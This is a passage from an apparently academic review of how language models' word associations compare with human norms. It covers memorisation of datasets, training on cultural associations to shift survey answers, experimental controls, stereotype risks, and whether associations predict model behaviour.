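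In a second experiment, the models rated how strongly words involve the senses and parts of the body. Kello and colleagues presented the words either in the lists that human participants had seen or in new lists that grouped words with similar ratings. If the models were recalling the study, the original lists should have helped or made no difference. Instead, the average correlation for vision rose from 0.35 with the original lists to 0.61 with the new ones, and for the mouth from 0.46 to 0.59.

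In a third experiment, models estimated how long people take to start reading a word aloud. Psychologists have published such times for decades, but the models' estimates explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation between words. Four simple facts about each word, such as its length and frequency, explained 34 per cent. A model that could recall the published times should have done better.

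These results are good evidence that the models didn't recall exact figures. The studies could still have had a weaker influence, because a model could have learned from them that "freedom" is abstract and "table" is concrete, then rounded its answer.

Another approach is to test a model on norms it can't have read. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) had GPT-4 rate how much a word's form resembles its meaning (as with "slurp"), then compared its ratings with human ratings released after it was trained. The two correlated at 0.63, while an older set of human ratings correlated with the new human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.55. GPT-4 could have read the older set, but Trott reports that whether a word appeared in earlier datasets did not explain the match. A model can therefore come close to human norms without having seen them, at least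 when the task is to give a number.

However, models do sometimes memorise data files. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a few rows of six popular datasets and asked for the next row. Both models could continue the opening rows of all six. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), reports that GPT-4 correctly completed 125 of 136 rows from a famous table of iris measurements, and GPT-3.5 completed 35. But in the later study, neither model could complete rows from further down the file for two of the six datasets, or reproduce any rows of a dataset that people had to register to download.

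Memorising a dataset also improved the models' predictions on it. When Bordt and colleagues slightly altered the numbers and reformatted the data, accuracy on prediction tasks fell by an average of 6 percentage points for memorised datasets but not for new ones.

A model as small as Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to have memorised much of the English SWOW file. *WinoWhat* cites research showing that memorisation increases with the size of the model and the number of times a text appears in its training data. The SWOW file has about 1.2 million rows, one for each time a person saw a cue, and far fewer people have reason to copy it than the iris table, which has 150 rows and appears in many programming tutorials. Llama's responses also don't look memorised, since they often differ from the most popular human ones and leave out most of the links in the human network. Its near-perfect agreement with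 people on top responses isn't evidence of memorisation, because Xiang and colleagues defined a match so loosely. Larger and newer models could have memorised more.

### Tests that would separate memory from learning

No published study appears to have tested whether a model has memorised the Small World of Words norms. The method of Bordt and colleagues would need only a small change to do so. A researcher would show the model several consecutive rows of the raw file and ask for the next one, but would have to allow for easy guesses. If 47 per cent of people answer "beach" with "sand", a model that always gives "sand" will get 47 per cent of the first responses to "beach" right without having seen the file, so only a clearly higher rate would be a sign of memorisation.

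A failure on this test would prove little, since a model may have memorised text that a particular prompt doesn't bring out. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) points out that commercial models may also have safeguards against repeating training data word for word, which can hide what they have memorised. The test also wouldn't detect a model whose training data included papers about the norms but not the norms themselves.

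A more sensitive test would use the sampling error in the norms. Suppose 30 per cent of all English speakers would answer "money" with "bank". In a sample of 100 people, the number who do so has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so the published association strength could easily be 0.26 or 0.35. Even a model that had learned perfectly how English speakers respond could not predict this error. Over many such cues, its estimates would differ from the published figures by nearly 4 percentage points on average. If they were consistently within 1 point, the model must have seen the table.

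Researchers could apply the same idea to existing models, whose estimates are much less accurate, by giving the old cues to a new group of similar volunteers. A model that had learned only from ordinary text should match both groups about equally well, while one that had memorised the norms should match the original group better. But associations change, so a model trained mostly on writing from 2011 to 2018, when the English responses were collected, might match the original group better without having memorised the norms. Recruiting 100 new people per cue would also be expensive, though a few hundred cues might be enough.

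Collecting responses to new cues would cost less, because researchers wouldn't need to repeat the old ones. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* recommends data that researchers have collected themselves, since a model can't have trained on it. But the English norms already include most common words, so new cues would tend to be rarer and probably harder for any model. Researchers would have to match them with old cues of similar frequency and concreteness. Using data published after a model's stated training cutoff avoids paying for collection, but outsiders can't verify the cutoff.

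The German norms that Aeschbach and colleagues released in April 2026 offer such a test. Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5, the models used in most of the association studies, came out earlier, so they can't have been trained on the finished file. But they could have been trained on parts of the data, because the project's website shows the strongest responses to each cue. A low German score would also be hard to interpret, because the model might be worse at German than at English.

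The same problem affects any comparison between the six languages whose norms are published and those whose norms are not. A model that matches people better in English than in Italian may have been trained on the English norms, or just on more English text. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* argues that small languages are more exposed to contamination, because they have little available text and it comes from a few sources that developers use repeatedly. Slovene norms might therefore make up a larger share of a model's Slovene training data than English norms do of its English training data.

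Researchers could reduce the problem of language skill by testing a model from before April 2026 and a later one from the same developer, in both German and Italian. If the later model improved much more in German, it might have learned from the release. The developer might instead have added other German text, so the evidence would be stronger if the improvement were limited to cues in the published file.

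None of these designs isolates the effect of training on papers about the norms. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's responses to cues that the papers often quote, such as "brewery", with its responses to cues they rarely mention. The two groups of cues would need equally strong top responses in the human data, because authors tend to choose examples with strong, memorable associations, which a model would learn even without those papers.

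Fully open models allow a more direct check, because their developers publish the training data. A researcher could search it for the SWOW files and for articles that quote them. These models are usually less capable than commercial ones, so even if the search found nothing, commercial models might still have seen the norms.

The risk of contamination will grow if word norms become a standard benchmark, as Conde and colleagues propose for ratings. They suggest that developers could write synthetic text to teach models the sensory knowledge they lack, then use the norms to measure progress. If that text drew on the norms, a higher score would no longer be evidence that the model had learned that knowledge from ordinary language.

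### When models change the human data

Contamination can also run from models into the human norms. Researchers finished collecting the Dutch and English norms before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots could not have contaminated them. Collection of the Mandarin, German and Slovene data continued after that date.

The German volunteers had little reason to cheat, since they were anonymous and unpaid, although a few received course credit. If someone pasted in a chatbot's answers, the project's checks for phrases, repetitions, misspellings and blanks would probably miss them, because a chatbot would give correctly spelled single words. Since 2024, participants have been able to compare their responses with the most frequent ones after finishing, so anyone who took part again might remember the popular answers. Comparing German responses to the same cues from before and after November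 2022 could show whether they became more uniform, though a change in who took part could also make them more uniform.

The German team's use of a language model to correct spelling is better documented. The team gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each of the 27,959 responses that ordinary checks had not recognised, along with the cue and the participant's other two responses.

If the model's 66 per cent accuracy on the test set held for all its corrections, about 9,500 responses would be wrong, or roughly 1 per cent of the data. Most of the errors would be in rare responses, where people and models differ most. Because the model was given the cue, it might have replaced an unusual word with one that it associates with the cue. A later study could then mistake the model's association for a human one. The release marks the stage of each correction, so researchers who compare models with the German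 norms can leave out this model's corrections and see whether their results change.

Models now also generate some of the ratings that researchers use to score associations. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* describes familiarity ratings that GPT-4o produced for more than 400,000 words and expressions. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* describes AI-generated ratings of five properties of German words, including concreteness and valence, and concludes that human ratings of concreteness are probably no longer necessary in most cases. Such ratings could conveniently fill gaps like the one in the Mandarin concreteness ratings. But a study that used them to test whether models' associations are more abstract than people's would rely on a model's judgement of what is abstract.

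Abramski and colleagues also posted the model responses from the LLM World of Words online, in files with one column for the cue and three for the responses. They could not share their edited version of the human data, because the SWOW licence forbids distributing modified copies. A future model trained on the model responses could learn to give the associations of three older models, and a researcher who compared it only with the human norms could not detect this.

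## Whether training on associations changes a model's survey answers

In both word associations and World Values Survey answers, untuned Llama is closer to Americans than untuned Qwen is, and Qwen is closer to Chinese people. This fits the idea that associations and values are related, but training on more Chinese text could also have moved Qwen's associations and its survey answers closer to Chinese people's independently.

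An experiment that changes the associations of a single model avoids this problem. If the model's survey answers then move towards those of the same population, something in the new training caused the shift. It is harder to show that the associations caused it, because a model trained on lists of Chinese words also gets practice in Chinese and in following instructions. Liu et al. and Dai et al. have both run such experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

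### Training on American or Chinese associations

Liu and colleagues trained each model on American or Chinese norms in two ways, which made eight trained models in all.

In the first, the model learned to list people's responses to a cue word, starting with the most frequent. The list for "mosquito" begins with "bite", "bug" and "itch" and has 79 entries, including "huge in canada" and "doug". The researchers left the model's original internal numbers unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. When they updated all the numbers instead, the models became worse at answering general questions.

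In the second, the model learned to rank ten human responses from most to least common. Its reward was the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the human one, which for ten words is

1 − 6(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₁₀²) / 990

where each *d* is the difference between a word's positions in the two rankings. Swapping the top two words gives a reward of 0.99, and swapping the first and last gives 0.02. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the model to earn higher rewards. The researchers settled on ranking after multiple-choice questions proved too easy and free generation too hard.

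The researchers then gave the models 221 survey questions that interviewers had asked in both the United States and China. They used English to compare the models with Americans and Chinese to compare them with Chinese people. They read the probabilities that the models assigned to the option numbers, so the models couldn't refuse to answer. The English introduction told the model that it belonged to a representative sample of people in the United States, while the Chinese one didn't name a country. This difference makes the two comparisons unequal, but it can't explain a change between the untuned and trained versions, which were given the same introduction in each language.

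The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's, where lower is closer. The trained models learned American associations in the American columns and Chinese associations in the Chinese columns.

| Model | Llama, to US answers | Qwen, to US answers | Llama, to Chinese answers | Qwen, to Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.324 | 0.388 | 0.459 | 0.415 |
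| Trained to generate | 0.392 | 0.355 | 0.421 | 0.325 |
| Trained to rank | 0.288 | 0.353 | 0.334 | 0.374 |
| Untuned, 70 or 72 billion parameters | 0.294 | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.328 |

The answers of all four models trained on Chinese associations became significantly closer to Chinese answers, and the earth mover's distance confirms this. Qwen's distance fell from 0.415 to 0.325 after training to generate associations, matching an untuned Qwen ten times its size.

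The American results are weaker. Three of the four models moved significantly closer to American answers by the Jensen-Shannon distance, but none did by the earth mover's distance. Llama's distance from American answers rose from 0.324 to 0.392 after it learned to generate American associations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen a great deal of English, or that Americans are too diverse to align with easily. Either could explain why training didn't help much, but not why it moved Llama further away.

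The comparison with larger models also depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues write that Llama, after learning to rank, outperforms the 72-billion-parameter Qwen on American values. Llama does better by the earth mover's distance (0.092 against 0.109) but worse by the Jensen-Shannon distance (0.288 against 0.262).

### The fifty most divisive questions

A model's answers can move closer to Chinese and American answers by the same amount. Liu and colleagues therefore selected the 50 questions on which the two populations differ most and checked which population each of the model's answers was closer to. After the models learned to generate Chinese associations, the number of answers closer to the Chinese population rose from 13 to 25 for Qwen and from 20 to 24 for Llama.

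Qwen's change is large, but it only took the model from leaning towards the United States to an even split with China, 25 out of 50, on these questions. Llama's change could be chance. At least four questions must have switched sides, and if each switch were equally likely to go either way, four would all go the same way one time in eight.

It is also odd that untuned Llama gave more Chinese-leaning answers than untuned Qwen, although Qwen was closer to Chinese answers over the whole survey. Qwen's low count is less surprising given *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which found that all 20 models it tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and that using Chinese prompts or Chinese-made models reduced this only slightly.

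For the models that learned to generate American associations, counting American-leaning answers and measuring the average distance from American answers lead to opposite conclusions about whether the training worked. Llama's American-leaning answers rose from 31 to 36, but its distance grew. Qwen's fell from 30 to 26, but its distance shrank. The measures can disagree because they cover different sets of questions, and because a model can move away from both countries' answers but further from one country's.

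### Freedom or equality, before and after

The question about freedom and equality is one example of a successful shift. The table gives the percentage who chose the first option on this question and three others. The trained models had learned to generate Chinese associations, and all the models answered in Chinese.

| First option | US | China | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, trained | Llama, untuned | Llama, trained |
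|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom matters more than equality | 77 | 34 | 83 | 33 | 93 | 83 |
| Believes in heaven | 65 | 12 | 71 | 18 | 97 | 85 |
| Believes in God | 79 | 17 | 41 | 29 | 94 | 87 |
| Believes in life after death | 69 | 12 | 90 | 36 | 95 | 87 |

After training, Qwen's share for freedom moved from slightly above the American share to almost exactly the Chinese share. Its earth mover's distance from Chinese answers on this question fell from 0.245 to 0.005, while its distance from American answers rose from 0.03 to 0.22. A general improvement in answering surveys would not usually move a model away from one population and towards another.

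Llama's share for freedom fell by 10 percentage points, which brought it 10 points closer to both the Chinese and the Americans. Llama also moved closer to both populations on the other three questions, because it started out more extreme than either. Training may simply have made it less certain.

Less certain answers can look like better alignment. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had 16 models answer World Values Survey questions as individual respondents from 12 countries. Llama 3.1 70B without instruction training had the smallest earth mover's distance from people's answers, even though its answers varied more than people's did. It matched individual respondents 50.3 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing each question's most common answer matched them 52.6 per cent of the time.

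Even Qwen's shift might reflect the order of the options rather than culture. In all four questions, the Chinese majority chose the second option, so a model that had become more likely to answer "2" would have shifted the same way. A similar explanation could apply to the two other examples that Liu and colleagues print in full, on belief in hell and on how often people have to pay bribes, where Chinese respondents chose later options than Americans. Other researchers have found that the order of the options affects models' answers, and Liu and colleagues used only one order. Reversing the options would show whether Qwen still chooses equality.

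The researchers selected these examples to illustrate the shift, and the results across the whole survey were more mixed. Trained Qwen moved closer to Chinese answers on five topics, including religion and ethics, but slightly further away on economic values and perceptions of corruption. The question about bribes is part of the corruption topic, so the model improved on that question even though its average for the topic got slightly worse.

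The link between particular associations and the model's survey answers is also unclear. Liu and colleagues point out that Chinese speakers answer "death" with "reincarnation" and "new life", and suggest that such responses contributed to the model's predictions about the afterlife. But one might expect a model that learned these responses to report more belief in life after death, and Qwen reported much less. People can associate death with reincarnation because they know the idea, whether or not they believe in it.

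### Larger changes in associations, smaller changes in values

If values transfer from the associations to the survey answers, the models whose associations improved most should generally show the largest gains on the survey, but Llama's results show the opposite pattern.

| Llama's training | Measure of association | Before | After | Change in distance from the population's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
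| Generate Chinese associations | Precision at 5 | 0.260 | 0.689 | −0.038 |
| Rank Chinese associations | Rank correlation | 0.211 | 0.226 | −0.125 |
| Generate American associations | Precision at 5 | 0.754 | 0.875 | +0.068 |
| Rank American associations | Rank correlation | 0.241 | 0.270 | −0.036 |

The two association measures have different scales, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but the emotional and concreteness scores of Llama's responses show a similar pattern. Training Llama to rank Chinese words raised the typical concreteness of its Chinese responses by only 0.02 points, while training it to generate them raised concreteness by 0.21. Yet the version trained to rank words changed more on the survey.

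One possible reason is that ranking associations resembles answering a survey, since both require the model to weigh a set of options against one another. Practice at this could improve its survey answers whichever words it ranked. Qwen doesn't fit this explanation, however, because on Chinese values it gained more from generating associations than from ranking them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why different methods worked best for different cultures.

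### A matrix for each culture

Dai and colleagues tried to separate what a model learns about one culture from what it learns about the word-association task. Their method, CultureSteer, trains a model on the associations of Americans, Britons, Oceanians and Chinese people together, but gives each group its own matrix for adjusting the model's internal representation.

Before a model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a row of thousands of numbers, *h*. CultureSteer changes this to

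*h*′ = *h* + ε*hW*

where *W* is the matrix for the chosen culture and ε is a small constant, 0.001, that limits the size of the adjustment. The researchers select the culture directly, so the prompt doesn't need to mention it.

Suppose that *h* had only two numbers, 2 for "danger" and 1 for "luck", and that the Chinese matrix had the rows (−1, 3) and (0, 0). Multiplying *h* by this matrix gives (−2, 6). If ε were 0.2, the new representation would be (2, 1) + 0.2(−2, 6) = (1.6, 2.2), and "luck" would overtake "danger". A different matrix could leave "danger" ahead, even if the rest of the model were the same.

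The researchers also trained a version without the matrices and tested each group's matrix on the other groups' norms. The table gives the weighted recall, in per cent, for K guesses per cue.

| Model and norms | Untuned | Trained without matrices | Another group's matrix | Own group's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, US, K = 3 | 12.4 | 36.3 | 36.2–36.3 | 38.1 |
| Llama, China, K = 20 | 24.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
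| Qwen, US, K = 3 | 15.2 | 37.1 | 34.7–34.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen, China, K = 3 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 19.3–19.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen, China, K = 20 | 24.1 | 44.3 | 44.5–44.6 | 58.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training without the matrices. This training accounted for 23.9 of the 25.8 points Llama gained on American norms, and the American matrix added the other 1.9. The Chinese matrix added 14.4 points for Qwen at K = 20 but only 0.3 at K = 3. Qwen's gain from the American matrix is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists Qwen's score with that matrix as 36.3, which is lower than its score without any matrix.

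Neither column isolates the effect of culture. A model without matrices can still learn Chinese associations, because it sees Chinese cues only with Chinese people's responses, so some of its gain could be cultural. The Chinese matrix is the only one trained on Chinese text, so the 14.4 points it added could partly reflect better Chinese. This problem doesn't affect the three English-speaking groups, for which the matrices added only a few points.

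When swapped in for the American matrix, the British and Chinese matrices performed about equally well. On American norms at K = 3, Llama scored 36.2 with the British matrix and 36.3 with the Chinese one, while Qwen scored 34.8 and 34.7. If the matrices captured cultural outlooks, the British one should have been the better substitute. Each matrix helped mainly with the norms it was trained on, and the results show no sign that similar cultures have similar matrices.

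### From associations to surveys and everyday knowledge

Dai and colleagues also tested the trained models on the World Values Survey and on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different cultures. They say that higher scores are better but don't explain how they calculated them. The table compares the gains on these tests with those on the association test at K = 20, each in points on the test's own scale.

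| Model and group | Association gain | Survey score, before and after | Survey gain | BLEnD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, US | 37.6 | 53.6 → 51.1 | −2.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama, UK | 26.0 | 51.7 → 53.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama, Oceania | 25.1 | 51.4 → 53.3 | 1.9 | – |
| Llama, China | 9.5 | 49.1 → 53.1 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen, US | 36.2 | 47.7 → 51.4 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen, UK | 27.6 | 48.3 → 51.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
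| Qwen, Oceania | 23.8 | 46.6 → 52.4 | 5.7 | – |
| Qwen, China | 34.7 | 46.9 → 49.0 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Scores rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons, which makes it unlikely that the training had no effect on these tasks. The exception was Llama's score on American values, which also fell when Liu and colleagues trained Llama to generate associations. Two independent experiments thus found that training Llama on American associations can make its survey answers less American. Llama's survey score was the highest before training, so it may have had more room to fall.

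Larger gains on associations did not come with larger gains on the survey. In both models, the survey score rose most for the group whose associations improved least, which was China for Llama and Oceania for Qwen. Llama's associations improved most for the United States, where its survey score fell. These results give no reason to think the relationship is positive, though four groups per model are too few to show that it is negative.

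BLEnD tests knowledge, not values, so gains on it can't settle the question either. Dai and colleagues conclude that correcting associations lays a foundation for broader cultural competence. But they didn't test the version without matrices on BLEnD or the survey, though it had produced most of the association gains and might have done equally well on both.

The same paper also has results on the reverse question, whether training on survey data changes a model's associations, though it presents them only as a comparison. The researchers gave the association test to models trained on survey data, and scores rose or fell depending on the training method. Training a model to predict how a population's answers are distributed raised Qwen's score on Chinese norms at K = 20 from 24.1 to 35.0, and its scores for the other three groups by 4.5 to 6.2 points. Training on survey questions and answers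 lowered Qwen's Chinese score from 24.1 to 14.6 and Llama's from 24.0 to 1.1. A score as low as Llama's suggests that the model had stopped doing the task properly, so it is weak evidence about values.

A cleaner reverse experiment would change a model's values without any training text. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to move a model on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map by altering its internal activity while it runs. Researchers could give the model an association test before and after moving it. If a move towards secular values also changed its responses to "church" or "death", that would be better evidence that values and associations are connected inside the model.

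### Controls that would credit the associations

To show that Chinese associations changed Qwen's survey answers, researchers would have to rule out the other things that the training supplied.

Researchers could first shuffle the data so that a model learned, for example, to answer the Chinese word for "death" with people's responses to "bicycle". The training data would contain the same words in the same format, but the links between cues and responses would be meaningless. If the model's survey answers still moved closer to those of Chinese respondents, the links could not be the cause.

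Models that learn by ranking need a similar test with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which a Qwen mathematics model improved by 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that, even when a coin toss decided the rewards and the input was meaningless, the effect of training depended on whether the prompt asked the model to solve a mathematics problem. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These results concern mathematics, but they suggest that training with a ranking reward could change a model for reasons other than the rankings the reward favours.

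Training on an equal amount of ordinary Chinese text, such as news or fiction, would test whether associations add anything beyond practice in the language. This comparison is especially important because Liu and colleagues argue that associations contain cultural knowledge that people rarely write down. Ordinary text would probably have some effect. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) studied how further training on different languages and sources changes the cultural values a model encodes, and traced the changes to particular training examples.

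The remaining control is to train a model on the wrong culture's associations. Liu and colleagues could do part of this without new training by giving the Chinese survey to the models they already trained on American associations. If these models also moved closer to Chinese answers, the change could not come from Chinese culture. A stricter version would translate the American associations into Chinese before training, so that the two training sets differed only in the population that produced them.

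In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate versions of a model on World Values Survey data from ten cultures, then asked every version to judge whether texts were offensive by the standards of each culture. If the training had taught cultural values, the Korean version should have done best on Korean texts, and likewise for the other cultures. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such pattern, and every version improved on the Spanish texts. The share of invalid answers from the instruction-trained Llama fell from 21 to 11 per cent, which suggests that the survey data had mainly taught it to follow instructions.

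Adilazuarda and colleagues also scored how distinct the versions were. For each culture, they divided its own version's result by the best result of any version, then averaged these ratios. Llama scored 0.76 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.92, where 1 means every culture's own version did best. But ten identical models would also score 1, because they would all tie. Qwen's higher score therefore doesn't establish that its versions had learned different values. A wrong-culture test should report the individual results as well as an average.

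Liu and colleagues report none of these controls in the paper or its appendices. They say they deliberately did not test each trained model on other cultures, because they intend it only for its own culture. Dai and colleagues came closer to such a control with their swapped matrices, but used them only on the association test.

Other studies show that such designs are practical. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) investigated how a small model, GPT-2, learns which sentence patterns a verb allows. The study trained separate copies on text that strengthened, weakened or reversed the evidence for a pattern, and on neutral text, and repeated the experiment from five random starting points. The model's preference rose by 0.73 with strengthened evidence, fell by 0.43 with weakened evidence and by 0.29 with reversed evidence, and hardly changed with neutral text (0.03). The changes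 were in the predicted direction in every run. An equivalent experiment with associations would strengthen or weaken the links between "freedom" and words of approval, then repeat the survey question.

Researchers should also check that training changes only the intended values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained models to rate one of ten basic values as less important. Their ratings of new descriptions of that value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other nine changed by only 0.2 to 0.6. Researchers could run a similar test with associations by training a model only on cues related to religion and checking whether its answers about religion changed more than its answers about work.

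### The risk of learning stereotypes

Liu and colleagues warn that cultural alignment could reinforce stereotypes and amplify existing biases. They still consider it less harmful than a single model for everyone, which would tend to apply English-speaking norms to people who don't share them. They recommend using a model trained on Chinese associations only in Chinese settings, and the original model wherever no suitable version exists. They also suggest letting users opt in and adding a separate check for stereotypes and generalisations, but they didn't test these safeguards.

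In the Chinese training data, for example, the list for "prison guard" includes "violence", "abuse", "handsome guy" and "Stanford University", the last presumably because of the Stanford prison experiment. Some of these responses come from films and famous stories, and training a model to reproduce the list gives it no information about which ones people regard as true of prison guards.

A model can also stereotype a population by exaggerating how much its members agree. Ziaei found that training a 70-billion-parameter model on World Values Survey answers raised its accuracy from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, but reduced the spread of its answers from 64 to 50 per cent of the human spread. For Nigeria, the spread after training was only 11 per cent of the human spread. Training on associations might not have this effect, since the lists contain rare responses as well as popular ones, and Qwen still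 gave a realistic share of minority answers to the question about freedom. But Liu and colleagues compared the models only with national averages, so their results don't show whether the trained models can represent the third of Chinese respondents who put freedom first.

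## Whether associations predict what a model does in use

Even when training on associations shifts a model's survey answers, they are still answers to direct questions about values. A word-association test would be most useful if it could predict the advice a model gives, its judgements about people, the stories and letters it writes, and mistakes such as suggesting wine after the Maghrib prayer.

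A result counts as a forecast only if researchers derive a prediction from the associations alone, then check it against behaviour they collect separately. If the associations are in the model's context when it acts, a match may only show that the model is consistent within one conversation. The prediction also has to be more accurate than a simpler guess. If a model tells nearly everyone with a health problem to see a doctor, researchers can predict that it will do so again without using its associations with "illness".

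*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists word association, generated text and decision-making as three places where a model's bias can appear. A model may show bias in one but not in another. Abramski and colleagues cite several studies in which bias in a model's internal representations did not reliably correlate with bias in its output. They argue, based on an experiment about stereotypes, that the associations a model writes may predict its behaviour better than its internal representations do.

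### Pairing words, then making decisions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to blame either of two people, GPT-4's answer pointed this out 98 per cent of the time.

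In their association test, the model receives two names or group labels and a list of words, and writes one of the two labels after each word. The score is

bias = (share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

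A second test turned each stereotype into a decision. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then had to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Averaged over the models, bias appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes in both the association test and the decision test, but the exceptions differed between the tests.

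| Stereotype | Bias in associations | Bias in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Asian names | no | yes |
| Hispanic names | no | yes |
| Buddhism | yes | no |
| Body weight | yes | no |
| The other 17 | yes | yes |

A researcher who predicted biased decisions wherever the associations were biased would have been correct for 17 of the 21 stereotypes, but one who predicted biased decisions for all 21 would have been correct for 19. This comparison is crude because it ignores how strong each bias was, but it shows why a forecast needs a baseline. The models' overall rankings also differed between associations and decisions. Larger models tended to have more biased associations, while bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size.

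Bai and colleagues tested the link more directly with GPT-4. They put both tasks into a single prompt and used logistic regression to relate each association score to the decision that followed. The coefficient was 0.986 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.753 to 1.219), so moving from a score of 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of a discriminatory decision by e^0.986, or 2.68. If GPT-4 made such decisions half the time at a score of 0, it would make them about 60 per cent of the time at 0.43 and 73 per cent of the time at 1.

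That is a sizeable effect, but using a single prompt for both tasks makes it weaker evidence that associations predict decisions. GPT-4 might already have paired Julia with "wedding" before it chose a workshop leader, and because a language model tends to continue a text consistently, the first answer could have caused the second. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so that they could match each decision with its own association score. They also acknowledge that the decisions mirror the association test, which may make them less like decisions in ordinary use.

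The form of the decision also affected GPT-4's answers, which were less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it chose between two. It approved of female students studying science 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities. Knowing only that GPT-4 linked science with boys was not enough to predict how much that link would affect a particular request.

### From forced pairs to free associations

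Bai and colleagues' test makes a model choose between given words, while the free-association tests behind the Small World of Words allow any reply to a cue. A model that has to choose between "girl" and "boy" for "chemistry" will give an answer even if it links the subject only weakly with either. In free association, "chemistry" may not appear in 100 runs with the cue "girl". Forced pairing can therefore detect small differences that free association misses, but it can't show whether a model would make the connection unprompted. A model could show a strong bias on one test and no measurable bias on the other.

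In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), the same models completed a forced-choice task and a free-association task, with five associations per cue in each of 126 runs. The purpose was to compare the models' answers with their internal activity, not with later decisions.

Abramski and colleagues looked for gender stereotypes in the free associations of the LLM World of Words. In the test described in an early version of their paper, they activated ten words, such as "mother" and "father", in each network and measured how much activation reached 50 adjectives. Half the adjectives were stereotypically female, such as "gentle", and half were stereotypically male, such as "dominant". The table gives the size of the difference between female and male starting words. A higher number means the activation followed the stereotype more consistently.

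| Adjectives | People | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Stereotypically male | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

These scores would be a good basis for predicting how the models write letters of recommendation. Llama should reserve words such as "dominant" and "confident" for men more consistently than Mistral, and Haiku should reserve "gentle" and "warm" for women more consistently than Llama. The adjectives come from a study of job advertisements, so advertisements would also be a natural place to test this. But the analysis covers only the networks. Abramski and colleagues write that it remains uncertain how far free-association norms predict behaviour in areas such as healthcare, recruitment and criminal justice.

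The analysis in which "doctor" activates "nurse" more than "doctrine" does cannot replace a test of the models' behaviour, because it predicts people's reaction times. It also barely distinguishes the four networks, whose effect sizes were all between 0.86 and 0.87.

*RPAM* (2026) comes closer to comparing a model's associations with its own outputs. It measured how strongly three models associated words or sentences with pleasantness, then had the same models judge whether those items were positive or negative. Mistral-Instruct scored single words, while Mistral and a version of GPT-2 classified sentences. Associating a word with pleasantness and rating it as positive are nearly the same task, so a good match between them would not show that a model's associations with "family" predict its advice about caring for a parent, although the paper's full title claims "high predictive validity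 in downstream outputs". Each model also had a different task, so the design can't show whether the model with the strongest associations behaves differently from the others.

### What models say they value and what they choose

Direct questions about values might predict a model's behavior better than word associations do, because they ask what the model approves of and not just what comes to mind. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested how well the answers to such questions matched the actions that seven models chose. They asked each model whether it agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In a separate task, the model chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. They averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task.

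The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. This sounds like a fairly good match, but the models agreed with most values and usually chose the actions that expressed them. Shen and colleagues therefore also calculated an F1 score, which concentrates on the less common cases in which a model rejected a value:

F1 = 2*D* / (2*D* + *M*)

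Here *D* is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value and chose the action against it, and *M* is the number of conflicts. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 the lowest, 0.18.

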